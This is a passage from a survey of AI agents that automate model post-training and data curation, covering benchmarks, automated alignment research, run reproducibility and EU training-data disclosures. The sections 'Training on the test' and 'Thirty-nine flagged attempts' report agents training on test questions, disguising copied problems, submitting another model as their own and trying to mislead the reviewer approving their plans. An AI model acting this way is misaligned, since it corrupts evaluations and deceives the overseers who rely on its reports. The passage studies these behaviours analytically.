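Curation-Bench fixes the data pool, the training method and the goal. In other tests, agents also have to find data, write the training code or repair a model already in use. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on and an internet connection, but no starter code. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) added purpose-built tools to the same task. *ParetoRSI-Gym* requires gains in mathematics, code, science, medicine and finance at once. Pioneer Agent, from the company Fastino Labs (Atreja, White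 and colleagues, 2026), builds and repairs small specialised models. For *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon entered an automated system in a public competition to improve a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Task | Budget | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Improve a small model on one benchmark | 10 hours on one H100 processor | 23.2 for the best agent, from 7.5 | 51.1 for the developers' own tuned versions |
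| AutoTrainess | The same, with added tools | 10 hours on one H20 processor | 26.9, or 23.2 without the tools | 51.1, as above |
| ParetoRSI-Gym | Improve one model in five subjects | Five rounds of up to 40,000 examples | +2.3 points for the best agent | None in the main results |
| Pioneer Agent | Build a small model from a task description | Up to 1,500 agent steps | +1.6 to +83.8 points on eight benchmarks | None in the main results |
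| A-Evolve-Training | Improve a model on reasoning puzzles | Four rounds of eight workers, over several weeks | 0.86, from 0.80 | 0.87 for the top human entry |

### Learning the answer format

Many of these gains come from teaching a model how to present its answers. A pretrained model may give the right answer, B, and still fail because it keeps writing after the letter. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the pretrained models' prompts, which raised the average score from 7.5 to 18.1 without further training. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, scored only 5.1 points higher than that in ten hours. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach about 30 just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

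Pioneer Agent's record on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fits this. The score rose from 5.3% to 72.6%, but more than four fifths of that gain came while the model learned the format, which brought it to 61.3%. The rest came after the agent's more interesting decisions, which were to train on worked reasoning and make other changes to the data. ParetoRSI-Gym's largest gain may also partly reflect formatting. Ministral-3-3B rose from 24% to 38% on medical questions, but the starting model often did not end its answers with an option letter.

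Agents beat professional developers on a few narrow targets. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. However, the agent was training for that one test, while Google was building a general assistant. Neither this comparison nor the 51.1 average shows what a skilled person would achieve with the same ten hours, one processor and one target as the agent.

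Nearly all the agents used ordinary fine-tuning and worked on data and settings rather than trying more adventurous methods. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training a model on 203,178 programming examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. It cut the set to 20,000, and the model solved 29% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. A final run on 30,000 examples raised that to 37%. The agent recovered sensibly, but a person who had trained such models before would probably have estimated the running time first.

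These scores date from March 2026, and agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, had scored 9.9. *TrainExplorer* (2026) evaluates newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same benchmark.

### Training on the test

An agent can also raise its score by cheating. PostTrainBench forbids training on test questions, and an automated judge checks each run. If the judge finds a violation, the run gets the untrained model's score. In an extended set of runs, the judge raised 23 flags against five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs.

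Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and in one case changed the function names, which disguised them. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, apparently because the online dataset labels them "train". Its 89% score on that benchmark therefore depends partly on the judge having caught every such run, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

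Other cases are closer to normal research. Opus 4.6 looked at which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples for those patterns of failure. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination. In ParetoRSI-Gym, agents are supposed to read their model's failures, as a human researcher would, and the final score is based on different questions. This seems a better way to test data work, because agents can diagnose failures but a model that has only learned the questions its agent could see is still penalised.

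### Keeping gains in five subjects

The gains are modest when the final score uses different questions from those behind the agent's feedback. ParetoRSI-Gym reports results for the checkpoint that did best on the feedback each agent could see, averaged over three starting models. Claude Code with Opus 5 gained 2.3 points, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6, and an open-source agent called CheetahClaw lost 0.3. Scores improved most in medicine and code. Mathematics scores generally fell, and Claude Code lowered one model's from 65 to 61.

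The agents also had trouble stopping at the right moment. In seven of nine pairings of agent and starting model, an earlier round was better than the last, so later data undid some of the gain. In 43 of 45 combinations of agent, model and subject, another round did better on that subject than the round with the best overall feedback, by 2.0 points on average. Human teams face the same trade-off, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether they would handle it better.

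### Human experience inside the tools

The most successful systems include rules that encode a good deal of human research taste. AutoTrainess gives its agent instructions for preparing data, running training, evaluating a model and keeping a log. It requires a small trial before any large run, and a written plan with a criterion for success. Yu and colleagues found that AutoTrainess helped a weaker agent more than a stronger one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 12.1 to 19.6, and GPT-5.4's from 23.2 to 26.9.

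They then removed the tools one group at a time, testing on one of the four starting models. The score was 32.6 with the full set, 29.1 without the data tools, 24.0 without the evaluation tools, 24.1 without logging and planning, and 20.2 without the training tools. For this agent, a dependable way to train and measure mattered more than help with choosing data. Even with all the tools, only 7 of the 111 trained models it sent for evaluation were improvements worth keeping.

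Pioneer Agent's rules are more specific. For every difficult case, the agent must add one correct example and one similar-looking example with a different answer. No label may appear more than three times as often as another. If the model scores below 80%, the agent should rebuild the data; between 80% and 95%, it should adjust the training settings; above 95%, it should add two or three examples for each remaining type of error. When the agent repairs a deployed model, the new version may get at most two questions wrong that the old one answered correctly.

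Experienced engineers make these kinds of judgements without writing them down. Atreja and colleagues report that the agent improved or preserved performance in all seven of their repair scenarios, while retraining on all the logged data lowered performance by up to 43 points. But that is a weak baseline, since some of the logged data was deliberately corrupted. It would be better to compare the agent with an engineer who has the same rules.

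### One point behind the best human entry

A-Evolve-Training offers the most direct comparison with humans. Shi and colleagues entered their system in an NVIDIA competition that gave everyone the same model and a set of logic puzzles. At the time of their report, the system ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries, scoring 0.86 against the leader's 0.87.

People wrote the starting recipe, which already scored 0.80. In each round, eight identical agents started from that recipe. One reran it to measure the noise, and seven tried different changes to the data or training. Another agent compared the results and wrote instructions for the next round. The researchers had first tried separate agents for data, training and evaluation, modelled on a human team, but abandoned them because errors built up as the agents worked from one another's unfinished results.

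In the third round, agents added data for equation puzzles, the visibly weak category, and raised accuracy on it from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The system's internal test score reached 0.93, but its score on the competition's leaderboard stayed around 0.85. When an agent instead reduced the share of equation puzzles, the internal score fell but the leaderboard score did not. For the fourth round, the system changed the agents' goal from raising the internal score to finding changes that might lower it but improve the leaderboard score. The internal score dropped to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

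Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system revised its own idea of what counted as evidence. By changing course after a record internal score, the system showed better judgement than Claude Code did in the Curation-Bench session. However, people had already written permanent instructions telling it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores, so it was applying a sound human principle to a new case. Shi and colleagues also ran only one campaign, and a rise of 0.01 could be chance.

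*EvoTrainer* (2026) goes further by letting the system rewrite the diagnostic tools it uses to judge training. It reports a result 4.39 points above a human-engineered baseline on a software engineering task.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with human specialists. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method with its data, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks.

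The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. This rewards methods that work on every benchmark. A method scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

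A monitor prohibited training data from the agent itself or any larger model, so the agents mostly had the small model produce its own. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 74% used the model's own outputs, usually with rules to label or select them. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% had the model write answers that did not give way to the user, then trained it on them. Larger training sets did not give better scores, and limiting the agents' choice of training objective mattered more than limiting their choice of data.

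On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### Twenty-eight human researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. They submitted 30 ideas, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the same way. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

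The agents had a large advantage in this contest. They tested roughly 150 methods per problem and learned from each result, while the people submitted an idea and never saw a score. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison for this reason. Some human ideas also counted as zero because they damaged general abilities, a fault that the people who proposed them might have fixed after one trial. The result shows that many attempts with feedback beat one careful guess, but it is weak evidence about whose guesses are better.

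A less publicised part of the study is more relevant to taste. The researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 in which the agent chose its own direction. Both groups did about equally well. If experienced people had a much better sense of where to look, the runs that started from their ideas should have done better. But the agents were free to abandon the human idea after a fair try, and the agents in both groups read the same survey of earlier research, so they may all have had much of the specialists' knowledge.

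### Data for a stronger model

The agents in that experiment trained models far weaker than themselves. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, so this trial is the part of the study closest to a data researcher's job.

In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 datasets. The best had around 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. Training on it brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Published recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more for this stage.

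That is impressively efficient, although the two jobs differ. The early version had already received some training on alignment data. The agent also optimised directly for the audit that gave the final score, while Anthropic's full training has to cover behaviour outside those ten categories. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

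### Thirty-nine flagged attempts

The researchers checked the agents' full records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, when repeating a method that already worked happened to score well. None became a reported result.

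The 2.4% rate is well below the 14% of runs flagged for Opus 4.6 in PostTrainBench, but the two studies had different rules and safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 did the final check of work by agents running the same model, so the figure is the share it recognised as cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could manipulate results in ways the monitor would miss.

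### Do the agents have taste?

Agents have preferences about data. ParetoRSI-Gym measures the overlap between two runs' lists of datasets as the number of datasets on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.24 for runs by the same agent and 0.07 for runs by different agents. It was no higher when an agent was training the same model both times, so the agents returned to favourite sources whichever model they were training. They also added fewer new sources as each run went on. A researcher with good taste would presumably choose different data for a model that is weak at mathematics than for one that is weak at medicine.

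Anthropic has tested taste more directly by comparing the next step Claude proposed with the one the person had chosen at 129 moments in research sessions. Claude's proposal won 51% to 64% of the time. With 129 cases the standard error is about 4 points, so 64% is clearly better than chance but 51% is not.

But one half is the wrong standard, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake. Suppose a researcher and a model have equally good taste, each choosing the right next step 70% of the time, independently of the other. Among only the moments when the researcher was wrong, the model will still be right 70% of the time and will appear to have much better taste. In reality, people probably err most on hard decisions, where a model would struggle too, so an equally good model should score below 70%. The test shows that Claude can often catch a researcher's mistake,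 but it doesn't measure how often Claude would have spoiled a good decision.

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the figure. Even if the ratings are accurate, the figure measures how much work Claude directs, not whether it picks better projects than a person would. The increase is evidence that Anthropic trusts Claude with more of these decisions, perhaps because it gets good results, costs less, or both. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the processors that train the models, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers.

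Agents need less taste when trials take little time and compute, as the 150 attempts per problem showed, but such trials are not always possible. An agent can be wrong most of the time if each experiment takes 30 minutes on a small model, but Shi and colleagues' system had to divide a few dozen resource-intensive runs among its ideas. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with behaviour that appears only after a model has worked for days, and suggest training models to forecast which experiments will succeed. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a related effort to generate many post-training tasks so that a model can learn the work from practice instead of from written rules.

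Sceptics argue that success on these benchmarks will not carry over to problems without a reliable score. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, who argued earlier in 2026 that automating alignment research is harder than it looks. When people have to judge the results, they can miss an agent's errors, and a confident but mistaken research programme may be worse than none. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction and limit their claim to failures that existing benchmarks can measure. All the tests described here fall within that limit, because each gave the agent a score to raise.

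## Can a run with a self-chosen curriculum be reproduced?

A good score from a self-play run or a curation agent's session is weak evidence for the method unless someone can get a similar score again. "Reproducing" a run can mean three things:

- **Replay:** start from the saved records of a run and arrive at the same model, ideally with identical weights.
- **Repeat:** follow the same procedure with fresh random numbers and get a similar result.
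- **Transfer:** use the recipe on another model or subject and get a similar benefit.

Each kind of curriculum has its own difficulties.

| Curriculum | Replay | Repeat | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | Needs the data in its original order | Training is easy to rerun, but the people's choices are not | Others can copy the shares without knowing how to adapt them |
| Set by a mixing algorithm | Needs the data and the final shares | Anyone with the code can rerun the search | The best shares can change with the size of the model |
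| Picked by success rate | Also needs the picks at every step | The rule is easy to rerun, but its picks will differ | The rule is easy to apply to another model |
| Self-written | Needs every task and the answer stored with it | The code will produce new tasks | Gains depend heavily on the starting model |
| Agent-made | Needs the final script and the pool | Needs the same agent | Others can run the script on another model |

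### One problem, two runs

Suppose a selection rule keeps a problem for training if at least two of eight rollouts succeed, and the model's chance of solving the baker's problem is p = 0.25 on each attempt. The rule drops the problem if no rollout succeeds, which has probability 0.75<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.10, or if exactly one does, which has probability 8 × 0.25 × 0.75<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.27. It therefore keeps the problem 63% of the time. If two runs start from the same model and draw their rollouts independently, the chance that one keeps the problem and the other drops it is

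2 × 0.633 × 0.367 ≈ 0.46.

In a batch of 512 such problems, the two runs would disagree about roughly 238 of them before either had changed a single weight.

More rollouts make runs more consistent only for some problems. DAPO drops a problem only if all 16 rollouts get the same reward. Under this rule, two runs would make different decisions only 2% of the time about a problem that each rollout has a 25% chance of solving, but 49% of the time if that chance is 5%. Every rule of this kind is close to a coin toss for some range of problems.

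Each disagreement then affects later choices. Suppose the first run trains on the baker's problem and its success rate on similar problems rises to 0.30, while the second run drops the problem and stays at 0.25. The rule will keep the next such problem 74% of the time in the first run and 63% in the second, so the run with the higher success rate also gets more practice. A proposer can widen the gap if it drifts towards algebra in one run and geometry in another.

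Feedback can also make runs more similar. If the selection rule drops problems once they become easy, the run that is ahead on those problems stops practising them and the other catches up. Small differences should therefore grow most among problems at the edge of the model's ability and shrink among those it is about to master.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much the part of a batch that carries a learning signal can vary. Its two runs used the same GRPO recipe on school mathematics with different seeds. From start to end, that part fell from 184 of 256 to 144 in one run and rose from 112 to 168 in the other. These four figures may reflect chance variation between batches more than a trend, and the final accuracies were fairly close, at 0.47 and 0.50.

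There is some evidence that self-play magnifies errors as well as random differences. *Survive or Collapse* compares its results with a theory of training on a fixed set of tasks with an unreliable verifier. In that theory, training starts to do harm only when

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

falls below zero. The paper treats the data gate as the verifier, so J = 1 − ε at a leak rate of ε. J was therefore still 0.6 at the 40% leak rate where accuracy collapsed, which the paper attributes to bad tasks changing what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose, because these runs rewarded the solver for agreement and the theory assumes a noisy check against the truth. The paper also gives only one result for each setting, so nobody knows how much the point of collapse would move in a repeat.

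### Rounding errors

Using the same seed should remove these differences, but rounding can bring them back. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation in language models' output to this effect. The software that runs a model adds numbers in an order that depends on how many requests it is processing at once, so the same prompt can get slightly different token probabilities on a busy server and a quiet one. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

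The company asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. This produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. For Feynman's birthplace, 992 of the 1,000 responses then continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the standard software took 26 seconds and the deterministic version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, another program for running language models.

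In reinforcement learning, one program commonly generates the rollouts and another computes the update, and the two can round numbers differently. Thinking Machines Lab found that training went smoothly when the two agreed exactly, but the reward collapsed partway through when they disagreed and nothing corrected for it. A statistical correction also prevented the collapse, so exact agreement matters more for replaying a run than for training well.

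At least some reinforcement learning runs can be reproduced exactly. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trains controllers in a robot simulator, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint. With different seeds, the standard deviation of the final score was 7% of its mean. When a language model is trained across hundreds of processors, unrecorded differences can arise in many more places.

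### How far apart do repeated runs end?

A finished model's scores vary when researchers test it again, and vary further when they repeat the training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each with different evaluation seeds. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8%.

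They then retested published models under one procedure. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. Averaged over ten evaluations, the three models scored between 28.9 and 31.3 on AIME 2024, while the model they were trained from scored 28.7. In these retests, most reinforcement learning on small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 brought no significant improvement. Reinforcement learning on base models brought significant gains, though usually smaller ones than ordinary instruction tuning did.

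Several teams have since repeated whole training runs. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) did so for plain GRPO on mathematics, *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) for an adaptive curriculum of visual Sudoku puzzles, *Search-E1* (2026) and *Dr. Free* (2026) for self-improving search agents, and *Video-Zero* (2026) for a model that trains itself on unlabelled videos. Each score in the table is a percentage averaged over three training seeds.

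| Training | Scores, or mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, *Bringing Value Models Back* | 50.2, 50.2, 49.5 |
| *AdaC-GRPO* | 58.6, 57.9, 58.1 |
| *Search-E1* | 44.0 ± 0.6 |
| Plain GRPO, same schedule as *Search-E1* | 42.6 ± 0.7 |
| *Dr. Free*, 3 billion parameters | 37.1 ± 0.6 |
| *Video-Zero*, video questions | 54.5 ± 0.7 |

The averages differ by about a point or less between runs, and the adaptive and self-improving systems vary no more than plain GRPO. These results give no sign that a self-chosen curriculum makes the final average less repeatable, though the path to it may differ. The 1-billion-parameter models in DataDecide sometimes varied by 2 points even though they trained on fixed bodies of text.

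But three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one from about 0.4 to 4.4. A team whose results varied widely between runs would also be less likely to publish the method. And the figure for Video-Zero uses each run's best iteration, so it leaves out any later decline.

Results on a single test vary more between runs than averages across tests do. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.9 points for the average but as high as 5.1 for AIME. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared runs that differed only in their seed and found that the variation between them was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote, which ignores differences between runs.

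### The same score from different models

Two runs can reach similar accuracy but produce models that behave differently. In *QLPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO had an accuracy of 68.7 ± 0.5 over three seeds, but its average answer length varied by more than a tenth, at 9,256 ± 1,076 tokens.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the problems a model solved before and after self-training. They divided the number it used to solve and now fails by the number it used to fail and now solves. For one method, which trains a model on its own majority answers, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 depending on the training seed. A researcher who ran only one seed might therefore report anything from nearly two problems gained for each one lost to about three lost for every two gained.

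Some of these gains and losses appear without any training. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on 200 problems, with one answer per problem in each test, it seemed to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six others. In another pair of tests, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4, which fits Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. To address this, Xu and colleagues collect 128 answers per problem and run the same tests on an untrained copy as a control.

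### Have outsiders repeated the self-play results?

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran Absolute Zero's released code with the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Coder models. They too found that self-play improved results when the model had only a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the starting model did slightly better than the trained one, but not significantly. The proposer also wrote harder questions as training went on, as its designers intended.

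When Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with one like R-Zero's, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system. A drop of that size could be chance, but the result does not support the idea that the reward helps in every system.

Repeats of published self-play systems remained scarce in 2026. *Dr. Free* beat the earlier Dr. Zero with every seed at both model sizes, but Dr. Zero had only one reported run to compare against. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) tested competition, one part of self-play, in a new subject and found no reliable benefit. In two pairs of runs, competition raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by 0.004 and 0.007. In blind comparisons of the answers, the competitive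 version won 28 times and lost 29.

Collapse may be easier to reproduce than success. Xu and colleagues trained one model by reinforcement learning three times with different random seeds, and it collapsed every time, though at different points in training.

### The best of ten random runs

An agent that tries many datasets and reports the best one will look good even if all of them are equally useful. If n scores come from the same normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best is

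μ + c<sub>n</sub>σ,

where c<sub>n</sub> is about 1.54 for ten scores and 2.25 for 50. In Curation-Bench, ten random selections averaged 31.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected best of ten is 31.9 + 1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 32.4, close to the actual best of 32.5. Fifty random selections would be expected to produce a 32.6. Kang and colleagues avoid the worst of this bias by comparing the agents with the best random run as well as the average one.

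The winner of a search will usually do worse when someone runs it again. If the true quality of the datasets has variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the share of the winner's lead that should survive a rerun is

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The ten scores in the Claude Code session described earlier average 33.1, with a variance of 0.28. If noise accounts for 0.09 of that variance, about two thirds of the winner's lead over the average is real, and its score of 33.7 should fall to about 33.5. This correction of 0.2 is small, but it is five times the 0.04 gain that led the agent to prefer its last policy.

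People who compare training methods face the same problem. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested its method against GRPO with three seeds. When each model had one attempt per problem, the new method won with only one seed, the one used in the main experiment. With 256 attempts per problem, it won with all three, so the claim about many attempts is much better supported. Agents make the bias worse mainly because they run more trials. Both people and agents can correct for it by rerunning the winner with new seeds, preferably on new questions.

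### What a replay needs

A seed controls more than its name suggests. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a computer screen, one seed picks 8,000 training prompts, shuffles them and drives the sampling of rollouts. A replay of a self-chosen curriculum needs these records:

- the starting weights, and the versions of the code, software libraries and hardware;
- every seed, with the state of each random-number generator at every checkpoint;
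- the pool of problems and the batches in order;
- every rollout and its reward, with the selection rule's running estimates;
- for self-written tasks, every proposal, the answer stored with it at the time and the data gate's decision;
- for an agent, its exact version, its instructions, everything it read, and its scripts, notes and scores;
- the tests and their settings.

Some teams already keep much of this. *CEC-Zero* (2025), which trains models to correct mistyped characters, fixes its software versions, forces deterministic calculations and records digital fingerprints that would reveal a changed file. For every iteration, Curation-Bench saves the agent's script, the list of chosen examples, the audit, the training output, the scores and the notes.

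Saving the rollouts makes a replay more reliable. If a developer saves only the seeds, one rounding difference can change a rollout, then a selection, then every later batch. Saved text and rewards let the developer train on the original batches even if rounding differs, although identical weights still require deterministic training. The rollouts need fairly little storage. A step with 512 problems, 16 rollouts per problem and 5,000 tokens per rollout produces about 41 million tokens. At four bytes per token, 1,000 such steps take up about 164 gigabytes.

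### Training a fresh model on a saved curriculum

Saved batches also allow a more informative experiment than a replay. A researcher could train a fresh copy of the starting model, with a new seed, on the tasks an earlier model chose. If the new model does as well as one that chooses its own tasks, the saved tasks are a useful dataset that others can reuse. If it does clearly worse, much of the benefit came from fitting the tasks to each model's own progress. A third run on the same tasks in shuffled order would show whether the order mattered.

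There is reason to expect a fresh model to learn somewhat less from the first model's curriculum. Suppose the first model solved a problem 50% of the time when it chose it, but the fresh model already solves it 90% of the time at that point in training. With groups of eight rollouts, the share of groups that provide no training signal, because all eight succeed or all eight fail, rises from 0.8% to 43%.

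Published tests of reusing a saved adaptive curriculum with a new learner are hard to find. The Self-Questioning Language Models experiment with problems written in advance used an untrained proposer, so it did not test a saved copy of an adaptive curriculum. SOAR's test on an unfamiliar collection was more about new problems than about a new learner, and Curation-Bench's datasets do not adapt during training.

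*RE-0* (2026) comes closer. It studies models that write programs to control a robot, and it repeated their training on identical data with two new seeds. On a restacking task, the starting model succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts, and the three trained models succeeded in 31, 44 and 36. On a task called "spill", the starting model succeeded in 34 of 50. The first trained model succeeded in all 50, but the other two succeeded in only 33 each. From the first run alone, spill would have looked like one of the method's clearest successes. The models shared a recipe, so the experiment does not show whether the data would help a different kind of model.

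### Code can be shared, and taste cannot

Automated curricula are easier to reproduce than the hand-made ones they replace in one respect, which is that developers can repeat the process of choosing. They can start an agent a hundred times from the same instructions and measure how much its choices vary. Snowflake's engineers set their data fractions by intuition, and they couldn't choose again without remembering the first time. Others can copy a published mixture, but they can't tell from it what the same people would have chosen for a different model.

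Shared code also lets outsiders find mistakes they would miss in a written description. The *Olmix* team, for example, learned from RegMix's public code that RegMix's proxy models were larger than their label suggested. Without the code, the two groups might have kept disagreeing about how small a proxy can be.

These advantages depend on what developers release. A company that keeps its recipes private can keep its logs private too, and automation gives it no new reason to publish them. Reproducibility also depends on access to the model behind a curation agent. If the company that supplies the model withdraws it, others can still run the scripts the agent wrote, but they can't repeat the search that produced them.

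## What do people still understand about training when the model chooses the data?

A complete log lets people replay a training run, but they may still not understand it. A developer might ask whether a model trained on the baker's problem at step 400, why the system chose that problem, and how it changed the model. Automating the choice can make the data and the reasons for choosing it clearer than when people chose by intuition, but it does little to explain how the data affected the model.

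### What did the model train on?

Software that picks or writes training data can log every choice. A developer can then search the log, for example, for every division problem from the past 1,000 training steps and the answer the system stored for each.

Training can produce too much text for a person to read. A single reinforcement learning step can produce 41 million tokens, or roughly 31 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 2,050 hours, a full working year, to read them. In practice people search the log, so they mostly find what they thought to look for.

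Outsiders usually have no log to search. In the European Union they get a public summary instead, because the AI Act requires one from every provider of a general-purpose AI model (a model that can do many kinds of task). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and a provider has to:

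- choose one of three size ranges for each kind of data, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion;
- name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content;
- state whether it trained on data from its users;
- state whether it trained on AI-generated data, name the models on the market that produced it, and give information about any other models that did.

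Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as commercially sensitive. The part on AI-generated data covers model outputs used directly for training, but not the use of AI to clean or enrich data. The table shows how these rules apply to the five degrees of delegation.

| Who or what chooses | What the summary would show | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
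| People | The main sources | The shares and the order |
| A mixing algorithm | The main sources | The shares, and the fact that an algorithm set them |
| The model's success rate | A description of the problem bank | Which problems the model practised, and when |
| A model that writes problems | The use of AI-generated data, and the model behind it | The problems, their answers and the data gate |
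| A curation agent | The pool, and any examples the agent wrote | The data policy and the rejected alternatives |

If a curriculum changes at every step, providers can therefore report only its total on the form. Two models could train on different halves of the same bank of 50,000 problems and have identical summaries. Providers may leave "dynamic datasets" out of their size estimates, though they should indicate whether a model keeps training on new data. If they train a model further after its release, they update the summary every six months, or sooner if the data changes substantially. But a curriculum can change thousands of times before the model reaches the market and the first summary is due.

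Self-play also doesn't fit the form well. The form describes synthetic data as the outputs of "another AI model", but in Absolute Zero one network both writes the tasks and learns from them. A regulator would probably count those tasks as synthetic data anyway, since providers must also describe their own unreleased models, though the notice doesn't settle the question.

Judging the form only by this standard would be unfair, because the Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Providers may add details voluntarily, but so far they have added few. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. It adds that specialised internal and third-party models produced examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety, but gives no proportions or order. The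 form requires a list of scraped domains, but OpenAI describes types of website instead. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, states that some synthetic data came from Anthropic models not on the market, but does not name them.

Providers have been slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five as of 12 January 2026. By 7 August, just after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab mostly graded them C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and found the language about synthetic data ambiguous. On 29 August, the EU's AI Office sent binding requests to more than 30 companies that had published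 no detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

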